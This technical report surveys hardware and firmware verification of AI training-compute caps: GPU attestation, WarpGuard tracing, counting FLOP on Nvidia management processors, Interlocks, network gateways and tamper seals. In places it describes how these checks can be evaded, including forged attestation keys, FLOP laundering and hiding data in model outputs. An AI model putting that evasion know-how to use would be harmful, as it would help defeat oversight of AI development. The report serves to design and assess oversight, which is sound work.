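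### Changes in behavior after loading

Even within a recorded session, attestation mainly shows what the machine loaded. NVIDIA says the attestation handshake typically happens once, at start-up. Corvex advertises proof that the system remains in a known state "at runtime", but even repeated valid checks of firmware and configuration do not record which instructions a program runs.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026) examines this limit for GPU programs. Five of its six authors list Nvidia as an affiliation. The paper cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can exploit a memory error in a GPU program. Specially prepared input makes the program write past the end of an array and overwrite a function's return address, so the GPU jumps to a different part of the code. The program's hash was correct when the GPU loaded it and remains correct,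 so a load-time check does not detect the attack.

The developer that an AI regulator suspects may also have written the program. It could deliberately leave such an error in the code and trigger it with a file that the log lists as training data. More simply, the approved program could read instructions from its data and follow them. In both cases the log would contain a hash of the file, but the auditor would have to understand what the file does.

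WarpGuard is designed to detect jumps that a program should not make. Before the program runs, WarpGuard maps the permitted transitions between blocks of code. It then records which blocks the CPU and GPU enter during the run, and a verifier compares the GPU's path with the map. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. Threads in a warp normally follow the same path, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp instead of one per thread, which cuts the number of records by up to a factor of 32. It also records which GPU program the CPU launched, where in the CPU's code the launch occurred, and what settings were used. This could reveal an attacker who substitutes one genuine program for another.

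Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, not on a data-center GPU. They reproduced Guo's attack in a program that should have added 1 to a value. The attack diverted the program to a function that added 10, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. They did not carry out the attacks on the link between CPU and GPU, but argued from the design that WarpGuard would catch them. The prototype collects records from the CPU without verifying them, and a person has to compare the recorded launches with the permitted ones.

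In eight AI inference tests, detailed tracing also made the programs 15.5 to 120 times slower. Coarser tracing, with one record per function, made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. If the smallest slowdown applied to a large training run, the run would need nearly twice as much GPU time. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code, and Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available hardware for recording a program's path. Lindenmeier and colleagues recommend adding such hardware to future GPUs, but this would not help with those already installed.

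WarpGuard also trusts the operating system, the drivers and the program that collects the traces. That is reasonable for a robot whose owner fears outside attackers, but an AI developer may control all three. Confidential computing could help by attesting to them at start-up, though the WarpGuard experiments did not test this. Two other limitations would particularly affect AI training. Common frameworks such as PyTorch can generate GPU code while they run, which a map made in advance does not cover. An attacker who has taken over a GPU program might also be able to alter the trace in the GPU's memory before the CPU collects it.

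### Software flaws and physical access

A flaw in confidential computing itself could allow a scalable attack. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes discover serious vulnerabilities, exploitable without physical access, in the protected environments of CPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system for GPUs as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Its researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia before publication, but outsiders can't easily judge how many flaws remain.

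Nvidia's goals for confidential computing include "protection against basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into the connections to the GPU or memory to read data, but explicitly exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Research since 2025 has shown that attackers with physical access to a machine can sometimes extract a server processor's attestation keys and use them to forge its reports.

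An owner who had the CPU's key could sign a false record stating that approved logging software was running, and then write any log it wanted. A genuine report from the GPU would not expose the fraud, because it covers only firmware. If the auditor accepted any valid CPU key, one stolen key might be enough to falsify the logs of a whole data center. Registering each server's key in advance would force the owner to break into every server whose log it wanted to falsify. For 16,000 H100s that could mean 2,000 servers, still far fewer than 16,000 separate GPUs.

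Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would have difficulty hiding a large effort to defeat the system. For use between states, they suggest combining it with tamper-evident seals, intelligence gathering and extra sensors while more trusted hardware is being developed. A power meter, for example, could show that a data center reporting idle GPUs was drawing as much electricity as a training run would.

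## Checking rules on the GPU's own management processors

An owner can keep a workload out of a signed log by running it outside the recorded session. New firmware that ran on the GPU itself and kept counting whenever the GPU was working could make this harder. GPUs already contain small processors that manage the main computing circuits, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a manufacturer could reprogram one of them to act as the guarantee processor. This would be the most capable kind of flexHEG an owner could get without new hardware. No manufacturer is known to have built it, so anyone judging the idea has to infer a good deal from chip documentation.

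### The processors and the data they can reach

Nvidia's management processors use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. According to *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), RISC-V International's summary of a talk by Nvidia vice president Frans Sijstermans, each Nvidia chipset typically includes 10 to 40 RISC-V cores. Some control a single function, such as a memory controller or a link to another chip, while others manage power, security or resources for the whole chip.

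The GPU System Processor (GSP) is the most obvious candidate for checking rules. According to *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (Tom's Hardware), Nvidia has used a RISC-V GSP since its Turing generation, and the GSP does work that the driver used to do on the host. The driver now sends high-level commands, and the GSP translates them into settings for the GPU's control registers. RISC-V International reports that the GSP has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers.

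A separate core called SEC2 handles much of the security work in confidential computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found evidence that SEC2 switches the GPU into its protected mode and produces attestation reports. It is also the only part of the GPU that can read the device's identity key. A guarantee processor running on the GSP would therefore need SEC2's help to sign anything on the GPU's behalf.

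Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that a guarantee processor could use. Public documents show only part of what firmware on an Nvidia GPU could do with each kind.

| Data | What it could reveal | What firmware could probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's size and current state | Documented access to the memory controllers, but no published reading speed |
| Instructions | Which operations the GPU performs | Commands from the driver, but perhaps not every program |
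| Performance counters | Operations, memory use and link use | Likely, because they are inside the GPU |
| Power readings | Whether the claimed work is plausible | Likely, but with uncertain accuracy |
| Network traffic | Which GPUs work together | No documented position on the main data path |

The most important uncertainty is whether the firmware can read the instructions sent to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the GSP communicates only with the part of the driver in the operating system's kernel. Instructions from ordinary programs may well therefore reach the computing circuits without passing through the GSP. If so, the firmware would have to use memory or the counters to determine what the GPU is doing.

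Even with permission for "full access", the firmware could only sample memory traffic, because an H100 can move about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, far more than a small core could read. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5 percent for power readings, but only for Fermi and Kepler, two GPU generations more than ten years old. The documentation gives no figure for the total-energy counter on the A100's chip.

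### Counting operations on one GPU

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need almost 800 years to reach the cap alone. A cluster of 10,000 would reach it in about 29 days, with each GPU contributing 10^21 FLOP. The firmware therefore has to count operations on each GPU, combine the counts, tie the total to one model and sign the result.

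Petrie and Aarne describe how to do this across many chips, but their method assumes an Interlock (the added device on the chip's main data path) that already has an accurate count for its own chip. This count could come from performance counters, a scan of the programs the chip runs, or an estimate based on power use.

Performance counters look like the best source of data for firmware. Nvidia hides them from the host in full confidential mode, but firmware inside the GPU could probably read them without showing them to anyone else. The governments would still have to agree on which operations count. If they counted only floating-point operations, a developer could lower its total by moving part of the training to integer operations. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak rate of 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second and 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per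 second.

If the counters proved unreliable, the firmware could assume that each GPU ran at its peak rate whenever it was in use. An H100's peak at 16-bit precision is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so by the firmware's count 10,000 GPUs would reach the cap in about 12 days, though they would have performed only around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Owners could not get around the cap by disguising a workload, but honest developers would lose more than half of their allowance.

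The developer could also declare its operations, and the firmware could then recompute a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU. If the GPU runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one unit's share is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second. A small core might reach 10^9 FLOP per second, about 2,000 times less.

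Even so, a slow core could catch many false declarations. AI training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. If each number in the result takes 20,000 operations to compute, a core that performs 10^9 operations per second could recompute 50,000 of them each second. If 1 percent of the numbers were wrong, a random sample of 500 would include at least one wrong number more than 99 percent of the time. The core would have to read the inputs before the GPU overwrote them, which may be the harder problem.

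Recomputing a sample doesn't reveal operations that the developer never declared, and those matter most for a cap. To find them, the firmware would still need the counters or a record of running time. With either, firmware is probably enough to count operations on a single GPU, though it is unclear how well the counters would resist an owner trying to make them read low.

### Combining the counts of 10,000 GPUs

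GPUs in a cluster constantly exchange intermediate results, so a simple running total would count some work twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends back its own result with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

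Their solution is a log with a separate entry for each chip.

1. Each chip restarts to clear its memory. Its Interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero.
2. When the chip sends data, the Interlock attaches the whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed and its count.
3. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
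4. The sum of all entries is the amount of computation that could have influenced the data.

In the example, the first chip ends with one entry of 2,000 and one of 1,000, which gives the correct total. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for 10,000 GPUs takes only about 280 kilobytes. A full record of every operation in the 29-day run would take about 250 terabytes, based on Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of 10 kilobytes per second for each chip.

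Real training runs also crash and restart. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the 29-day run would have about 156. If every GPU received a new session ID after each interruption, the log would grow to 1.6 million entries, or 44 megabytes. The firmware could keep the log shorter by treating each signed checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) as a single source.

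Attaching the log to the data is much harder without an Interlock. An H100's NVLink connections carry data to nearby GPUs at up to 900 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, so protecting all this traffic would take 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second. That is about 3 percent of an H100's total computing power, but tens of thousands of times more than a small management core could handle. The GSP contains encryption hardware, but its speed is not public.

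On Blackwell, Nvidia already encrypts the links between GPUs in a server. New firmware could perhaps control the keys and share them only with GPUs that take part in the count. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar key exchange for flexHEG devices, in which each device first checks that it is approved to communicate with the others. On Hopper, the links inside an eight-GPU server are unencrypted, so the firmware would have to use weaker methods, such as comparing samples of the sender's and receiver's memory. Traffic between servers also passes through network cards, which run their own firmware.

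A simpler method would add up the local counts in a registered cluster and attribute all the work to one model. This needs no access to the data path. It would suit a developer that uses all 10,000 GPUs for one run, but it would overstate the compute used for a model if the developer shared the GPUs among several projects. It would also miss a secret connection to GPUs outside the cluster.

Firmware alone therefore cannot give a precise count across a large Hopper cluster, and it is unproven on Blackwell. Ansari similarly says that proving a training-compute limit on AI chips still requires research and development. Ansari's main concern is scale, and even Nvidia's largest protected environment, with 72 GPUs, covers less than 1 percent of the cluster in this example.

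### Tying the total to one model

A developer could try to reset the count by training for 29 days, saving the model's weights, restarting the GPUs and reloading the weights as if they were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". To prevent it, the firmware has to account for everything that enters the cluster from outside.

One safeguard is to hash all incoming data. An auditor who has inspected a dataset signs its hash, and the firmware accepts only data with a matching signature. Even a slow core could hash the training data itself, because it arrives slowly. If a dataset of 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes up 40 terabytes, each of the 10,000 GPUs receives an average of only 1.6 kilobytes per second over the 29 days.

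Keeping everything else out is harder. Limiting the speed of incoming data would not be enough, because the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up only 810 gigabytes. They would arrive in about 14 hours at the rate the whole cluster reads its training data.

Confidential mode might help. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that all inputs and outputs in this mode pass through encrypted transfer buffers. Firmware that controlled the keys could in principle refuse any data without an approved hash. That possibility is an inference from how the mode protects customers, and Nvidia doesn't offer such a function.

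Petrie and Aarne's other safeguard is a long delay before outside data may enter. With a delay of 90 days, a developer trying to reach 10^26 FLOP in ten separate runs would need about 1,100 days instead of 290. An auditor or a public blockchain can confirm that the hash of the data existed on a certain date, so the GPU doesn't need to track the date itself. A developer recovering from a crash shouldn't have to wait, so the firmware would have to let it reload a checkpoint along with the signed count so far.

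### Signing the result and stopping at the cap

At the end of the run, each GPU holds part of the model. The firmware would hash these parts, combine the hashes into one, and sign a certificate that links the combined hash to the run's total compute. A regulator could later compare this hash with the hash of a model the developer has released. The published certificate would state only that the total was below 10^25 FLOP.

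New firmware could probably handle this step. SEC2 already signs attestation reports with a key derived from the GPU's permanent identity. An update could let SEC2 sign the count as well, or certify a new key for the GSP to use. Neither change seems to need new circuits, though this is an inference.

The firmware could also enforce the cap, because the GSP controls the GPU's resources and could presumably stop allocating them to programs. Checking the total once a minute would be accurate enough, because the cluster performs 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, which is 0.0024 percent of the cap.

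### How the option compares with 25 design goals

Petrie and Aarne set out 25 goals for a full flexHEG system. The ratings below apply them to new firmware on Nvidia GPUs already in data centers, without added seals or other hardware. Most of the ratings are judgments based on public documents, because nobody is known to have tested such firmware.

| Design goals | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
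| Runs general-purpose checks | Met for simple rules | The cores are programmable but slow |
| Can access workload data | Partly met | Good access inside the GPU, poor access to traffic |
| Keeps accurate time | Partly met | Can count cycles, but may need outside proof of the date |
| Can control the chip | Probably met | The GSP manages the GPU's resources |
| Checks rules automatically | Partly met | Simple counts are feasible, complex rules need research |
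| Protects against non-invasive attacks | Partly met | Secure boot helps, but firmware can contain flaws |
| Resists invasive attacks | Mostly not met | No seals and no tamper response |
| Communicates confidentially and authentically | Partly met | Depends on the GPU generation |
| Stores data confidentially | Partly met | Can encrypt logs, but has little protected memory |
| Accepts only agreed updates | Not met | The manufacturer's signature is enough |
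| Has no surveillance or control backdoors, has no intentional flaws, and lets third parties verify its integrity (3 goals) | Not met today | Outsiders can't inspect the firmware |
| Adds little cost or power use and fits existing cooling and racks (4 goals) | Met | No new parts |
| Has little effect on connection speed, false alarms, reliability, ease of proving compliance, and workflow (5 goals) | Unknown | Needs tests on real clusters |
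| Ready for large-scale use by 2027 | Very unlikely | No known development program |
| Works with different types of AI chip | Poorly met | Each maker must write its own version |
| Can be added at short notice | Partly met | Quick to install once someone has written it |

Automatic checking is difficult because many rules are less exact than a FLOP cap. For example, governments might want to count only training, not the use of finished models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier meant to detect disguised training from GPU measurements. Such classifiers could help firmware sort workloads, but owners could find ways around them, as miners seem to have done with Nvidia's limiter. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the measurements and checking them again later with an improved classifier, so that a covert adversary could never be sure it had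 escaped detection.

The new code could make remote attacks more dangerous. It would have to read declarations from the developer and messages from other GPUs, and a mistake in handling them could give an attacker control of a processor with access to the whole GPU. Nvidia has a partial defense, a small program it calls a separation kernel, which divides a core into partitions that can't interfere with one another. The company could put the guarantee code in a separate partition.

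Physical attacks on the GPU are not easy either, even without a secure enclosure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that opening the package to probe the circuits carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

An update could add the flexHEG rule that k of n parties must sign new firmware, but the manufacturer could still sign a later version without that rule. More simply, governments that only want verification could each keep their own list of approved firmware hashes and reject certificates from GPUs running anything else.

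The hardware burden on developers is low, but false alarms could be very disruptive. In a large training run, one halted GPU can interrupt all the others. If the firmware wrongly halted each GPU once a year, a cluster of 10,000 would have 27 extra interruptions a day, about five times as many as one would expect from the Llama 3 figures for a cluster of that size. Keeping the number below one a day would require GPUs to average more than 27 years between false alarms.

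Petrie and Aarne chose 2027 because companies are building huge data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. In April 2025 they estimated that analyzing existing network-card processors for use as guarantee processors would take 2 to 4 person-years, and that describing and checking workloads in detail would take about 24 more person-years. If integration proved straightforward, deployment could follow within 2 to 4 years, by firmware update or retrofitting. A project that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Counting running time at the peak rate would be much simpler and might be ready sooner.

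### Evidence from a mobile GPU

All of these functions depend on the GPU running the right firmware. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a way to check this on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, in response to an attack called MOLE. A Mali GPU has a small management processor, and the operating system loads that processor's firmware from an ordinary folder without checking a signature. An attacker who controls the operating system can replace the firmware and then copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second or secretly change the output of an AI model.

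FAARM moves the check to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which the operating system can't alter. The monitor hashes the firmware, verifies the manufacturer's signature and confirms that the version number is higher than the last one it accepted. It then loads the firmware and locks the memory that holds it. Without the lock, an attacker could swap the firmware after the check but before the GPU used it.

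The hash and signature check took 1.34 milliseconds on average over 100 runs. Locking took another 0.22 milliseconds, for a total of 1.56. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds. FAARM blocked every altered or outdated version in 50 attempts for each type of attack.

However, Hasan emulated the whole system in Google Colab, an online programming service, rather than on a physical Mali GPU, and used ordinary files in place of the protected version counter. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure is logically sound and that the cryptography is fast. It provides little evidence about attacks on real hardware, where Hasan acknowledges that FAARM still needs testing.

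The result applies only partly to data-center GPUs. An H100 already checks Nvidia's signatures with a security processor on the chip, so it doesn't have the gap that FAARM closes. The low overhead is still encouraging for makers of other AI chips that lack such a check, although hashing a larger firmware file would take longer. Also, most data-center servers use Intel or AMD processors, which don't have Arm's secure monitor.

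A more important difference is that FAARM is designed for an attacker who has no physical access and can't compromise the secure monitor, while a developer that wants to exceed a compute cap may own the whole server. FAARM also trusts the manufacturer completely, since it accepts any new version with a valid signature.

### Whether a rival state could trust Nvidia's firmware

A government that relies on another country's chips has two reasons to distrust their firmware. A hidden function might let the manufacturer spy on the government's GPUs or shut them down. A deliberate flaw might also let the manufacturer's home country break the agreement while that country's GPUs kept issuing valid certificates. Attestation can't rule out either risk, because it only identifies the firmware.

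Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but most of the firmware for confidential computing remains closed to outsiders. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State University, therefore infers what the processors do from recordings of the driver's messages to them, compared with Nvidia's patents. It doesn't establish exactly which processor performs attestation. An Nvidia talk attributed it to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents attribute it to SEC2. The difference didn't matter for the paper's analysis, but a foreign inspector would want to know which code signs the evidence.

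Publishing the source code would help most, and Petrie and colleagues recommend encouraging Nvidia to publish the GSP's. Outsiders could look for flaws, compile the code themselves and check that the result has the same hash as the firmware on the GPUs. Nvidia might prefer to publish only the guarantee code and the separation kernel, to protect more of its trade secrets. But the guarantee code would depend on other cores for its data and signatures. If SEC2 contained a backdoor, it could report the approved hash while the GSP ran different code.

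Governments could also send experts to examine the code in private. Petrie and colleagues imagine both sides reviewing each design decision and investigating any that look suspicious. This would protect trade secrets better than publication, but the experts would have to return for every update. They might also miss a deliberate flaw that looked like an ordinary programming mistake. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's security code appears to be formally verified, meaning someone has proved mathematically that it has certain properties. Outsiders can't check a proof about code they haven't seen, and a proof covers only the properties its authors chose to prove.

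A chip could have a backdoor in its circuits even if its firmware is perfect. Inspectors could take randomly chosen GPUs apart and compare them with the design files. If 1 percent of the GPUs had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, assuming they recognized the change. Petrie and Aarne propose this kind of inspection for a small, open-source guarantee processor. A whole GPU is far more complex, its design is secret, and the factory made it before foreign inspectors could watch production.

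Designers of new hardware can reduce the need for trust by using guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs. A firmware update can't do this on an Nvidia GPU, because Nvidia designed all the cores and signs the firmware for them. A rival state would therefore have to trust Nvidia to some extent, whatever the update contained.

Measurements from outside the GPU could at least expose some false reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores tests that infer how busy a GPU is from timing and memory behavior, even when neither the server nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the current flowing to a GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A detector built only from examples of idling and inference flagged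 at least 99.9 percent of the time segments with forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the "permitted" examples, the detector can later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a problem. Kimpson's method also identifies the kind of work, not the number of operations. An inspector could use it to show that a GPU was training when its firmware reported it idle, but couldn't use it to confirm that a declared run had stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

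## Guarantee hardware added to existing servers

Technicians could add a part as small as a current sensor to an existing server. They could also add a complete guarantee processor, either as an extra card or inside a replacement for an existing component. An independent company could develop the processor and publish its design, so that a rival government would have to trust less of Nvidia's secret firmware. Retrofitting would also suit countries that cannot buy the newest GPUs. But an owner can detach an added component more easily than a circuit inside the GPU, so its security depends largely on where it sits and whether anyone would notice its removal.

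### Three places for a guarantee processor

The simplest place to add guarantee hardware is a free expansion slot. AI servers connect drives and extra cards through PCIe, the standard link between a server's components. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, each tray has eight PCIe slots for drives, and operators may not need them all. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, so a card in such a slot could take snapshots of the memory at random times and store their hashes. An auditor could later ask the developer for the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the model changed between them.

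Any competent maker of PCIe cards could probably build this card, but its requests pass through other components in the owner's server, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to return false data. Nvidia's confidential computing also currently blocks the card's reads, so an owner could not combine the card with signed workload logs until Nvidia changed this.

The management module is another candidate. Servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets operators monitor and restart a machine remotely. Newer designs put it on a removable module that follows the open DC-SCM standard. The NVL72's version is slightly smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections, so a security company could make a replacement without redesigning the server. Replacing this module is less risky than replacing a network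 card because the GPU's speed does not depend on the module.

A management module can already measure power. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes a system in servers from Bull (now Atos) that records the power use of a whole server blade 1,000 times a second. These readings would show when a workload starts, stops or changes rhythm, but not individual operations, because an H100 in training performs about 4 × 10^11 of them between two readings. The module might also be able to read GPU memory over PCIe. However, the GPU's data does not normally pass through the module, so an owner could feed it false readings while the GPU worked as usual.

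Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers. It connects a GPU to GPUs in other servers, and an NVL72 has one card for every GPU. The card can observe all the traffic it carries and read GPU memory. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card already contains programmable processors and encryption hardware, and handles up to 800 gigabits per second.

Network traffic is harder to falsify than a memory reading because the receiving GPU needs the real data to continue the training run. An owner who gave the card false data would spoil the run unless the receiver could undo the change. The card's memory readings can be falsified like those of any other PCIe device.

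Nvidia could add guarantee functions to its own network cards through firmware, but other companies could also supply them. Amazon uses its own network cards in NVL72 systems, and its Nitro cards already help keep customers' virtual machines apart. The main obstacle is that large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption systems around the cards they use. Replacing those systems would probably be possible but expensive.

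### The Interlock design

A guarantee processor gives the strongest evidence when the GPU cannot exchange data without it. In Petrie and Aarne's Interlock design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the GPU pass through the guarantee processor or through a buffer that it can read. The processor can record, encrypt or stop this traffic.

Outsiders then do not have to trust the GPU's own reports about its communications. A hidden function in the GPU might falsify a performance counter, but it could not send a result to another machine without the Interlock handling the data. The Interlock's designers also need to know much less about how the GPU works internally, so they could adapt the design to other makers' AI chips more quickly.

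A replacement network card alone would not meet this condition in most existing servers. GPUs also exchange data with neighboring GPUs over NVLink, and with the server's CPU. An NVL72 has a separate front-end network for storage and the internet, plus a management network. An owner could use any unguarded connection to bring in data, bypassing the Interlock. A full retrofit would therefore need a guarantee processor on each connection, or an enclosure that closed off the connections without one.

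The Interlock could sit closer to the computing circuits, for example in the GPU's memory, but that would require a new chip and the Interlock would have to handle much more data. On an existing server, the practical place for it is a network card or a separate relay. Designers could make the work easier by leaving encryption to the card's existing hardware and having the guarantee processor control the keys and read a sample of the data.

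### How devices form an encrypted group

Training on thousands of GPUs requires constant communication, so the guarantee processors must be able to identify which other devices can be trusted. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure.

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others, using each device's unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices that it will send data to.
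3. It obtains their public keys from an outside authority, which can refuse the request, or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its own private key. It can also check that the sender has approval.
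7. The recipient loads the session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

A device outside the group would receive only unreadable data. This would prevent an owner from secretly joining two approved clusters with an extra cable, as long as all the clusters' traffic went through Interlocks.

The choice in step 3 determines how much an authority learns. If every group needs the authority's approval, the authority sees the layout of each cluster before work begins and can limit time or bandwidth. With a stored table, the authority learns nothing and the system works in an isolated data center, but somebody has to compile the table. Under a treaty, each government that monitors how the devices are made could publish its own table, and others could compare the tables.

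Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. A group of 10,000 devices therefore needs 10,000 keys, whereas a separate key for every pair would require about 50 million. However, an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and could then read those senders' traffic or forge messages in their names. To limit forgery, senders could occasionally sign a hash of their earlier messages with their private keys, which they never share.

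Some network switches also save time by adding up results from many GPUs as the data passes through. They cannot do this with encrypted data unless they join the group, so each of these switches would need its own guarantee processor.

### The cost of encryption

The amount of cryptographic hardware needed depends on where the Interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne apply their estimate of 75 operations per byte to three positions and compare the totals with an H100's peak rate for 8-bit integer operations.

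| Traffic that passes through the Interlock | Data per second | Share of the H100's peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, leading to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| GPU memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

These figures are rough estimates of the work involved, which the GPU would not have to do itself. Dedicated circuits can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, so they add almost no delay, and many network cards already have them. Encrypting the traffic between servers is therefore unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

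An Interlock without enough cryptographic hardware to authenticate all its traffic could authenticate a random sample. The sender attaches real signatures to some blocks of data and fake ones to the rest, following a secret schedule it shares with the receiver. The receiver checks a random selection of the real signatures. If it checks 1 percent of all blocks, an attacker who alters 500 blocks has about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99^500) of escaping detection. But an attacker who needs to change only one block will probably succeed, and anyone with access to the cable can read the data.

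### What an Interlock cannot see

An Interlock observes what enters and leaves a GPU, but not the calculations in between. To count operations, it needs a local measurement, such as the GPU's performance counters. Rechecking a sample of the declared calculations would require reading the GPU's memory over PCIe, and the owner might falsify those readings. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to fake a whole workload using false memory readings and genuine network traffic.

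The same problem occurs on a larger scale in an NVL72. Its 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, and guarantee processors on the network cards can monitor only the traffic that leaves this internal network. Petrie and colleagues allow a single guarantee processor to cover several AI chips in one enclosure. Designers could therefore treat the whole rack as one device, but they would have to accept that the work inside it was mostly hidden from the guarantee processor.

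Whether this matters depends on the rule's compute limit. A developer could not hide a run of 10^25 FLOP in one rack, because 72 GPUs would need about 11 years to perform it at the H100 training speed used earlier, and even GPUs three times as fast would need almost four. If the limit were 10^23 FLOP, a developer could hide a run that reached it, since 72 GPUs at the H100 speed would need only 40 days.

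### A gateway without a trusted processor

Both sides of an agreement have to trust an Interlock, and a public design isn't enough to solve this problem for added hardware. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya cites research in which attackers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon. This added no circuits and would be almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He also notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed.

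*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway between a data center's network and the outside world. The gateway hashes all data passing through it and sends the hashes to an inspector, who can later demand the original data for a check at a separate facility. The developer and the inspector each supply some of the gateway's processors. Passive optical splitters divide the light in the fibers, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment transmits and can check it independently.

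The gateway also has to stop the developer from hiding messages in details that the hash does not cover. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could encode a message, and overwrites header fields that are unused or freely chosen. Some of these fields must contain random numbers for security, which the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

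This design has a narrower purpose than an Interlock on every GPU. It tries to keep the owner from getting the results of a forbidden training run out of the data center, but does not detect the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's ordinary answers. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every GPU answers users at full speed, and exactly reproducible outputs could reduce the leak. Until developers can provide them, the gateway offers little protection against a patient owner with a large inference business.

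Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at that speed with programmable network switches, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem.

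Similar taps between servers could reveal more about the work itself, but the faster internal links are harder to split. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says it is unresolved whether the light would need amplification after the split, and recommends starting with a demonstration on servers that only run finished models.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

All of these designs fail if the owner can open a server and connect a cable that bypasses the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure would show that someone had opened the server. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting methods used to monitor nuclear materials, such as seals and continuous video. Data centers usually have cameras already, but inspectors would need assurance that the owner could not edit the recordings.

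Attackers have reportedly defeated some seals from the Cold War. Layers of protection help because an owner would have to replace each broken seal with a convincing copy and explain the missing video. An owner might manage this once, but doing it on thousands of servers between two unannounced inspections would be very risky for one that wants to appear compliant.

Inspectors also have to decide how much equipment to put behind one seal. A large enclosure is easier to design, since it can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack, but technicians will have to open it more often for repairs. Meta's Llama 3 run had roughly one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 GPU-hours, a figure that Cankaya and colleagues use as an approximate failure rate. It implies the following intervals:

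| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | 5.7 years |
| H100 server | 8 | 8.6 months |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 29 days |
| Data center | 10,000 | 5 hours |

A sealed rack might need attention about once a month, though not every failure requires a technician to open the enclosure, and Blackwell GPUs may have a different failure rate. Each visit would give the owner a chance to tamper under the pretext of a repair, so an inspector or a camera would have to monitor the work. Operators could instead install spare GPUs and leave failed ones in place until the next scheduled inspection.

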